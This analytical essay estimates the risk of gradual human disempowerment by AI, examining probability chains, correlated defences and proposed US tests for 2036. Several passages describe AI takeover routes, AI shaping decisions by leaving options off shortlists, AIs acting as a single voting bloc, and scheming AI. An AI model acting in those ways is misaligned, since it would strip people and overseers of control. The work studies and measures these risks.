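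The 14% depends entirely on the inputs, though, and different kinds of skeptic would choose different inputs. The table compares three kinds of skeptic with the same proponent.

| Skeptic | Work | Ownership | Government | Correction | Result | Work's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has some doubts about every step** | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% | 14% |
| **Expects wages to disappear** | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.7% | 0% |
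| **Doubts only that AI will replace people** | 5% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 1.5% | 100% |

Davidson resembles the skeptic in the second row, who already expects fast automation and so shouldn't be much more worried by further reports of it from METR or anyone else. The skeptic in the third row disagrees with the proponent only about automation, so a few years of surprising progress could bring them most of the way to the proponent's position.

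With an earlier deadline, work would account for more of the gap. For 2050, the skeptic in the first row might lower their number for work to 10%, and the proponent might lower theirs to 60%. If their other inputs stayed the same, work would account for about a third of the gap. Two people arguing about 2050 may therefore think they disagree mainly about technology, then find that most of that disagreement disappears when they discuss 2100.

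The first question covers only whether human work will lose its value by the deadline, but the speed of the change also matters, because a change that takes five years leaves much less time to respond than one that takes fifty. Suppose the skeptic learns that the change will be fast if it happens at all, and raises the chance that correction fails from 20% to 50%. Their estimate of the overall risk then rises from 0.4% to 1%, a larger increase than if they became certain that work would lose its value. So news about the pace of automation may matter most as evidence about people's chances of stopping the process.

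### Defences that fail together

The skeptic's estimate is low because three defences would all have to fail after human work lost its value: owners' control of their companies, governments' accountability to people, and people's ability to notice the loss and reverse it. Kulveit thinks skeptics count on these defences too easily. He calls their reasoning a shell game because when one defence is questioned, they point to another.

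In his experience, people who hear that automation could take away workers' economic power reply that the state will redistribute the money. If he says that a state might care less about people it doesn't need, they count on democratic institutions and cultural values to restrain it. If he says that culture might also drift away from human interests, they suggest that markets or governments could fix that. He considers each answer reasonable on its own, but objects that the same change, the end of the need for people, would weaken all of these institutions. Each time someone shifts the job of protecting people to another institution, that institution has to do more.

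Kulveit noticed this pattern most often among people who specialise in one of these fields, but he is drawing on his own conversations, which are weak evidence of how common the mistake is. Having a backup is still reasonable, though its value depends on whether it would work after the other defences had failed. A second generator makes a hospital safer, for example, but if both generators draw on the same fuel tank, an empty tank will stop them both.

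The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose three defences each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause that makes each defence fail with probability 90%. To keep each defence's overall chance of failure at 20%, it must fail about 12% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

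0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.12³ ≈ 7.5%

This is about nine times as high as before, even though nobody has become less confident in any single defence. It is higher because each failure is evidence of the common cause. The chance that the common cause is present rises from 10% to 45% after one defence fails, and to about 86% after a second fails.

| | Independent defences | Defences with a common cause |
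|---|---|---|
| **One defence fails** | 20% | 20% |
| **A second fails, given that one has failed** | 20% | 47% |
| **The third fails, given that two have failed** | 20% | 79% |
| **All three fail** | 0.8% | 7.5% |

A common mistake in using the chain, illustrated by these hypothetical numbers, is to treat the defences' failures as independent. A skeptic makes this mistake by considering each defence as it stands today, giving each a 20% chance of failing and multiplying the three numbers. With the common cause, the right inputs would be 20%, 47% and 79%, which would raise the skeptic's overall estimate from 0.4% to 3.7%. The proponent's estimate would then be seven times the skeptic's instead of 66 times. The unstated assumption of independence would therefore account for more than half of the original gap, measured in logarithms.

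The American forecaster Nate Silver ran into this problem in August 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But a candidate who had survived five stages would probably be the favourite, so his chance at the sixth should have been well above 50%. Trump won the nomination. Silver could have been unlucky, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but his method would have produced a low number for almost any candidate.

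The common cause has to be something still unknown even once we assume that nobody needs human work any more. The chain has already made that assumption by the time it reaches the three defences, and a careful skeptic has taken it into account. One possibility is that companies, states and culture served people's interests mostly because people were needed. If so, all three defences would weaken at once.

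Another possible cause is AI that can't be trusted. Davidson relies on aligned AI, human wealth and the formal power of officials to keep decisions in people's interests, and he concedes that these protections would be much weaker without alignment. Owners, ministers and voters would all be relying on advisers with similar flaws. Roger's numbers imply a 28% chance of scheming or other serious dishonesty, nearly three times the 10% in the example. But Davidson would say that any extra risk from this cause is risk from misaligned AI, and doesn't strengthen the case for gradual disempowerment as a separate danger. That objection affects how people classify the risk much more than how large it is.

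Kulveit also doubts that future AI can serve as an independent defence. Alignment researchers often tell him that either aligned AI will solve the problem, or nobody will manage to build it and humanity is doomed anyway. He replies that a powerful AI will probably come from a large company or a government, rather than being a faithful personal assistant that someone built in their garage. By then, weaker AI would have spent years reducing the role of people inside that organisation and changing what it rewards. The powerful AI would be aligned with whatever the organisation had become, so if Kulveit is right, people could not rely on it to rescue them from that organisation's failures.

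### Routes that a single chain leaves out

A chain of four steps describes only one way the outcome could happen. It could also happen if the steps came in a different order or if some of them never occurred. For example, a government could automate its police and army while most people still had jobs, and then stop answering to anyone. People might also keep their wages and property but let AI make so many decisions that nobody could take back control.

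If the skeptic thinks of three such routes and gives each a 1% chance, independent of the others, their total rises from 0.4% to about 3.4%, nearly all of it from routes that the original chain left out. Breaking an argument into more steps makes this problem worse, because every added step lowers the result while the calculation still omits the alternative routes.

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, uses another four-premise chain to argue for permanent disempowerment by 2100. The premises are that AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible, that people will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity. The argument doesn't require people to lose their jobs first, so someone could reject every step of the gradual story and still accept it. The last step is also hard to define.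 When a reader criticised the argument, Dung agreed that he could have explained more clearly what he meant by disempowerment.

Adding the risk from Dung's route to the risk from the gradual one takes care, because each route can affect the other. A successful takeover would end the slow process, which lowers the chance of gradual disempowerment. But the slow process could make a takeover easier, because AI might already run factories and ministries, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse an order. Kulveit makes a similar point about coups.

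This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% if people still do most of the important work, and 20% if society has handed most of it to AI. If there is a 30% chance of that handover, it adds 3 percentage points to the risk of takeover, more than seven times the skeptic's 0.4%. The chain doesn't include any of this added risk. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how a skeptic could reasonably think gradual disempowerment is very unlikely to run its full course and still want to slow it down.

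It also helps explain why Duvenaud works on gradual disempowerment even though he expects the future to end in some other disaster. He told Wiblin that research on the more familiar loss of control to AI is still massively underfunded. He considers research on gradual disempowerment even more neglected relative to its importance, though much harder to make progress on.

### Whether one defence can rescue the others

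In the chain, disempowerment happens only if all three defences fail, so one working defence is enough to prevent it. But proponents often argue that a loss of influence in one part of society spreads to the rest.

If any one failure always led to the others, three independent defences with a 20% chance of failing would give a risk of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

instead of 0.8%. After multiplying by their 50% for work, the skeptic would reach about 24%, almost the same as the proponent's 26%. The skeptic wouldn't have changed any of their four inputs. They would only have changed their mind about what happens after the first failure.

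The truth could lie anywhere between these two extremes. Let r be the chance that the defences still standing repair the ones that have failed, in cases where at least one has failed and at least one survives. The risk from the three defences is then

0.008 + 0.48 × (1 − r)

The table gives the result for several values of r, after multiplying by the skeptic's 50% for work.

| Chance that working defences repair the failed ones | Skeptic's overall estimate |
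|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.4% |
| **90%** | about 3% |
| **50%** | about 12% |
| **0%** | about 24% |

Even a small chance that repair fails adds a lot to the overall risk, because one or two defences are much more likely to fail than all three. The skeptic's figure of 0.4% therefore requires near-perfect repair.

Davidson's best answer is that success can spread too, because people who kept their wealth would also keep their power over culture. A public with accurate information could then vote for governments that keep owners in control. He accepts that failure can spread in the same way, and he thinks culture could become very hostile to people if they had already lost their wealth and legal protections.

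The common cause in the earlier example makes it more likely that all three defences fail, but also that all three hold, which happens about 61% of the time compared with 51% if they are independent. If any one failure were enough for disempowerment, the common cause would therefore lower the risk from 49% to 39%. The shared dependence Kulveit points to raises the risk only if a surviving defence could otherwise have restored the others.

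A proponent and a skeptic who have compared their four probabilities should therefore also discuss what would happen if owners lost control of their companies while elections still worked. Voters and officials might be able to restore the owners' control, or the companies might already have too much influence over the government. Cases in which people lost control of one institution and used another to regain it would be better evidence about r than further argument over the four probabilities.

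## Which observations by 2036 would favour either side

An observation can favour one side only if the two sides gave it different probabilities in advance. Suppose some event is 60% likely by 2036 if proponents are right and 20% likely if skeptics are right. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Someone who gives the proponents a 10% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 9, and the event multiplies those odds by 3:

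1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, and the estimate falls to about 5%. These numbers are illustrative. Both sides should write down their own before the result comes in, because afterwards either side can explain away almost any result.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

Many proponents expect the worst to come late, after years in which AI makes most people better off, so they may give visible signs by 2036 only a 30% chance. Skeptics might give them 10%, since a recession or weaker unions could produce similar signs. If the signs appear, the likelihood ratio is again 3, and a 10% estimate that proponents are right rises to 25%. If they don't, the ratio is 70/90, about 0.78, and the estimate falls only to about 8%, because neither side expected to see much by then.

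The table shows how this depends on when the proponent expects signs to appear. It starts from an estimate of 10% and keeps the skeptics' figure at 10%.

| Chance of visible signs by 2036 if proponents are right | Estimate if signs appear | Estimate if none appear |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 25% | about 8% |
| **60%** | 40% | about 5% |
| **90%** | 50% | about 1% |

If there is little sign of disempowerment by 2036, proponents who expect the whole process to take a few years would have to concede a lot, while those who expect it in the 2080s would hardly have to concede anything. Asking proponents for a date first would therefore make the evidence easier to judge.

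Public contentment is weak evidence too. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that losing control to AI might feel like a convenience or a relief. If he is right, a survey in 2036 that found people happy with AI would fit both views.

### Ten proposed tests

The tests below are for the United States, which has some of the best data. Each test has two proposed thresholds, and a result between them favours neither side. Some of the data don't exist yet.

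| Measure | Data source | When to read it | Favours proponents | Favours skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour share, read together with growth** | Bureau of Labor Statistics, national accounts | Average of 2034–36 | At least 8 points below 2025, with output growing over 4% a year | Within 3 points of 2025, with output growing over 4% a year |
| **Participation in work, ages 25–54** | Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey | 2036, outside a recession | Below 75% | Above 80%, although AI can do most tasks |
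| **Profits that reach human owners** | Federal Reserve accounts, company filings | Average of 2032–36 | Companies pay out less than half the share of profits they paid in 2016–25 | They pay out at least as large a share as in 2016–25 |
| **Spread of wealth, as a guide to asset income** | Federal Reserve accounts by household wealth | 2036 | Richest 10% hold over 80% (supports only the claim that most people lose influence) | Richest 10% hold 73% or less |
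| **Taxes from work against spending on people** | Congressional Budget Office, Census Bureau | 2036 | Work supplies under half of federal revenue, and real spending per pupil and pensioner has fallen | Work supplies under half, and that spending has kept up with output per person |
| **Policy where voters and AI owners disagree** | Opinion surveys, legislative records | Questions chosen by 2032, answers in 2036 | Voters get their way on under 25% | Voters get their way on at least 50% |
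| **Owners' orders to AI-run companies** | Shareholder votes, company filings | 2036 | Companies carry out under half of the orders within a year | They carry out over 90% |
| **Reversals of AI delegation** | A public register of harmful cases | Cases from 2030–34 | People take the decision back within two years in under 20% of cases | They do so in over 60% |
| **Officials' overrides of bad AI advice** | Audits that plant known errors | Every year from 2028 | Officials catch under half of the errors | They catch over 80%, and agencies act on them |
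| **Ability to work without AI** | Drills run by regulators | Every year from 2028 | Under half of critical services can run for a week | Over 90% can |

Skeptics differ in which observations would test their views. Davidson already expects wages to disappear, so for him a collapse in the labour share would be little evidence for either side. A better test for him is what happens when owners give orders to AI-run companies. That row comes closest to the crux that Roger and the proponents' co-author reached.

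AI capability isn't in the table because the two sides can agree on it and still disagree about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 would affect the American economy. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

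What these observations show still depends on AI capability. If machines can't do everything by 2036, a high labour share that year would be little evidence about a world where they can. The survey handles this by collecting a separate forecast for each level of progress, and people using the table could do the same. In 2036, they would first record what AI can do and then look up the probabilities they had written down for that case.

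The row on taxes also has a condition, because it tests how a government treats people once it no longer depends on taxing their work. If taxes on work still supply most federal revenue in 2036, the row will favour neither side, and skeptics couldn't cite generous pensions that year as evidence for their view.

### Results that both sides expect

The share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one will probably fall whatever AI does, because the population is getting older. According to EPI's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, people over 65 made up 17.9% of the population in 2024 and will make up 21.2% by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in projections that run to 2036. A record number of Americans outside the workforce in 2036 could therefore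 favour neither side, so the table uses people aged 25 to 54.

The economists surveyed expected a larger fall if AI progress is rapid. Their forecasts for that case were 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, according to a blog summary of the survey (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). A straight line between the two gives about 58% in 2036, roughly four points below the CBO figure. But Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

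The uncertainty is also wide. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the survey's 10th-to-90th percentile range for labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress as 54.7% to 62.3%. The top of that range is almost the same as participation in 2025, so even if rapid progress arrived on schedule, a normal-looking figure in 2030 would be little evidence against either side.

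Unemployment would be a worse test than labour force participation, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Under rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment to reach 6% by 2030 and still be 6% in 2050, even though they expected participation to keep falling between those years.

Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects AI to make the economy only 1% larger by 2036 than it would otherwise be. If output grew several times faster than projected, people who expect slow diffusion would have to reconsider, but Davidson and the proponents would not, because both expect AI to produce a lot of growth.

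Total public spending is also easy to misread. CBO projects that federal spending will reach 24.4% of GDP in 2036, driven by Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt. Much of that increase would come from a growing number of pensioners, so it wouldn't show that the government had become more generous to each of them. Spending per pupil and per pensioner is a clearer measure.

As a useful baseline for wealth concentration, the economists forecast that if progress is rapid, the richest 10% of households would hold 75% of wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050, up from 71.2% in 2025. Reaching the proposed threshold of 80% by 2036 would put the country 14 years ahead of that forecast.

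### Counting who can decide

Government statistics describe wages and taxes far better than they describe who makes decisions. To fill that gap, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power if any one member left.

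One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A hypothetical example shows why this tells us more than counting seats. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. The committee then replaces its human members with AIs one at a time.

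| AIs on the committee | Trios made up only of people | Mixed trios | Trios made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each AI takes one human seat, but the first already removes six of the ten all-human trios. Once the third AI is seated, the AIs can make decisions on their own, and people need at least one AI's vote to decide anything.

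Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, because AIs gain a say. In a second route, human disenfranchisement, people lose their vote but AIs don't gain one. For example, if the committee shrank from five people to three, two people would be enough to decide.

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose three of the five human members would choose plan A, but an AI prepares the shortlist and leaves it out, so they vote only on plans B and C. All ten possible three-person majorities are still human, so a count based on the final vote would not reveal the AI's influence. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the routes because people don't know about the options they never see. An auditor would have to treat the shortlist as a separate decision, and could test it by putting some rejected options back at random and recording how often people choose them.

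The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The committee could reach that state with only three AIs if they were copies of one system that always voted alike. They would win every vote, however the two remaining people voted. Auditors therefore need to know how independent the AIs are as well as how many there are.

A human dictator is also a single coalition that decides everything, so this end state could result from power concentration among humans as well as from the disempowerment of all humans. Telling the two apart requires looking at who is in the coalition.

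Boudreaux argues that people might not recover from an AI-run end state because the AIs would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. Counting coalitions can't confirm any of this. But Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which is the idea behind the drills in the table. Switching off the AI in a hospital or tax office for a week would show which tasks the staff could no longer do.

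RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Boudreaux cares most about trends, such as changes in how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

### Telling use of AI from loss of influence

People can use AI much more without losing any influence. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from those that take it away. If everyone's code came from AI, programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might be building things they could never have built before. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now make apps and simulations.

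Krueger suggests looking at whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they had in mind has more power than one who types a request and picks the best result. Having many options isn't enough if people can't predict what each will do, as in his example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. He also suggests interviewing people about how they use AI in a particular job, which would help explain what a rise in adoption means.

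His objection applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, an online dashboard that collects measures of AI's influence over important parts of society, along with related news. It can help researchers find out where AI is spreading, but they would need another measurement to know whether people in those places had lost anything.

Measures of human activity can mislead in the same way. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* describes a citizen who uses AI to write thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation. The agency can't process them all, so it either restricts who may comment or stops taking comments seriously. A researcher who counted comments would see public participation rise as it stopped having any effect.

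A fall in the rate at which officials override AI advice could mean that they are giving up control or that the AI is making fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI recommends decisions in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and officials correct 80 of the mistakes. The override rate is 8%. If the rate falls to 0.8% a few years later, the AI may be making only ten mistakes, of which officials correct eight, so they are as careful as before. Or it may still be making 100 mistakes, of which officials correct only eight because they have mostly stopped reading its advice.

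An auditor can separate these cases by planting recommendations that officials should reject and counting how many they approve. Krueger suggests this to find out whether people are merely rubber-stamping AI decisions. A commenter on his post replied that such tests mostly cover mistakes that are easy to anticipate. They also miss failures by the institution, such as an official who spots an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an agency that takes months to respond. The proposed test therefore also measures whether agencies act on the errors their staff report.

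Whole programmes can also go wrong, and the question is then whether people take back the decisions. The Dutch government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, which helped bring about the government's resignation in 2021, according to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*. Skeptics can fairly cite this as a case where elected politicians faced consequences for relying on an automated system. But the harm was obvious, and the government still needed its citizens. The resignation also doesn't prove that people now make the decisions. The register should count a case as a reversal only if people have taken back the decisions or rewritten the rules the system follows.

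To test whether policy follows voters or AI owners, researchers should choose questions on which the two disagree and independent experts are divided or side with the voters. A job guarantee would be a poor choice because the public supports it but only 13.7% of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues do. A government that refused to introduce one might be listening to economists rather than AI companies. Researchers should take the questions from opinion surveys rather than bills, because a list of bills would omit any law that politicians didn't propose for fear of campaign spending against them.

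Such defeats could happen without AI systems having political aims. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* argues that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning it into political influence, and that disempowerment can generally be expected to start with people acting for their own local reasons. A run of victories for AI companies would mainly support the claim that most people lose influence.

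### One score for a whole country

A pilot index published in 2026 tries to measure how exposed 27 countries are to democratic decline made worse by AI. It covers economic inequality, the quality of public information, conflict among elites, the state's ability to regulate, and political polarisation. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark, the least exposed, to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies.

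Of the index's 117 indicators, 88 describe the health of democracy in general and 29 concern AI, so its ranking may repeat much of the information in older democracy rankings. The index also measures vulnerability, so a low score doesn't show that a country's people have lost influence to AI. Its measure of state capacity leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which matters a great deal to proponents who expect officials to end up approving what AI proposes.

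The method used to combine the index's five scores implies an answer to one of the main disputes. If a country scores 90 on one measure and 10 on another, its ordinary average is 50, the same as for a country that scores 50 on both. Its geometric average, the square root of 90 × 10, is only 30. The ordinary average treats strength in one area as making up for weakness in another, as skeptics do when they expect elections to correct failing markets. The geometric average is closer to the proponents' view that one failure weakens the rest. Because New Zealand does relatively badly on polarisation, it ranks 10th with the ordinary average and 19th with the geometric average.

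The index would be more useful for making a forecast than for settling the question. If AI speeds up democratic decline, countries with high exposure should decline faster after 2026 than equally democratic countries with lower exposure. Researchers could check this in 2036 with a measure of democracy that isn't part of the index.

### A countdown that cannot be checked

A simulation could in principle replace all these tests by predicting when disempowerment will become irreversible. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments focus on visible crises and hand more decisions to AI because people seem slow. Experts on long-term problems then leave, until nobody can challenge what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's main simulation, disempowerment becomes irreversible after 18 years, plus or minus 3. Common safeguards, such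 as a formal right to contest AI decisions, delay this to about 25 years.

The central equation is simple:

C next year = C × (1 − δ × D − α)

C is people's capacity to challenge and change what the AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions they have delegated to it. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, δ, at 0.08 and the loss from disuse, α, at 0.09. α applies only when people don't use their capacity. If they delegate everything and never use it, they lose 17% of their remaining capacity every year.

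Sahoo doesn't specify the threshold below which capacity is too low, which is needed to turn this into a date. The table shows the date for several possible thresholds, assuming complete delegation and disuse from the start.

| Capacity at which the loss becomes irreversible | Years until people reach it |
|---|---|
| **50% of the starting level** | about 4 |
| **25%** | about 7 |
| **10%** | about 12 |
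| **3.5%** | 18 |

A different threshold could give a very different date from the same equation. The "plus or minus 3" is also unexplained. The model is deterministic, so the margin can't come from chance. When Sahoo varies the two rates of loss, the result ranges from 8 to 50 years.

The equation allows capacity only to fall or stay the same, so if people keep delegating, capacity will eventually drop below any threshold. That is why people reach the point of no return in every version, a result Sahoo finds reassuring. If training restored 5% of the original capacity each year and everything else stayed the same, capacity would settle at about 29% and never reach the lower thresholds in the table. We can't learn from the simulation whether people would recover, because the equation leaves recovery out.

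The evidence for the two rates is no better. Sahoo cites research finding that people who rely on AI become 10–15% less accurate each month at correcting it, but treats this as a yearly rate. A monthly loss of that size would compound to 72–86% in a year. Sahoo also claims that people's skills decay by 10–20% a month without practice, but the paper cited for this is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

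Sahoo also tests the idea against the US federal budget and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo puts the first figure at about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so it would be roughly 5%. Even if the decline is real, almost all of it happened before AI could have been making budget decisions.

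The 18 years should therefore not change anyone's estimate. Some of the measurements Sahoo suggests are still worth making, including how long experts stay in jobs preventing problems and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Sahoo also warns that a complaints procedure can make people trust AI decisions more even if complaints almost never succeed, so auditors should record both how many challenges people make and how many change the outcome.

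### Adding up the results in 2036

Several tests may point the same way without being independent evidence. The labour share, participation, taxes from work and the spread of wealth could all change because of one event, the replacement of workers by machines. Treating those changes as independent would give them too much weight. For the skeptic whose chain of probabilities came to 0.4%, five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to about 49%.

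To avoid counting the event more than once, each side has to estimate how likely the next result is given the results already in. Suppose the labour share has collapsed, which was 60% likely if proponents are right and 20% likely if skeptics are right, a ratio of 3. A fall in tax revenue from work is then 90% likely if proponents are right and 75% likely if skeptics are, a ratio of only 1.2, because less pay usually means less tax. Together, the two results raise a 10% estimate that proponents are right to about 29%. Treating them as independent, with a ratio of 3 each, would raise it to 50%.

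Readers can reasonably group the tests by cause and count each group roughly once. The economic rows might form one group, and overrides and drills another, since both depend on whether people have kept their skills. An unexpected combination of results would be especially informative. For example, if the labour share collapsed but owners could still direct their companies and voters still won most of their disputes, that would be good evidence for Davidson's view.

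Some results will also arrive too late to act on. It takes up to four years to see whether a government adopts a policy, so researchers would have to choose the questions by 2032. Wages can be misleading for longer, as they were in the accounting example. Planted errors and drills give earlier warning, since officials may lose the ability to correct an AI long before anyone's income falls.

Those early tests also have the least data. If regulators ran the first drill in 2036 and found that 60% of critical services could manage for a week without AI, nobody would know whether the figure had fallen from 95% or risen from 40%. Regulators would need to start the drills by about 2028, while many offices still employ people who remember how to do the work themselves.
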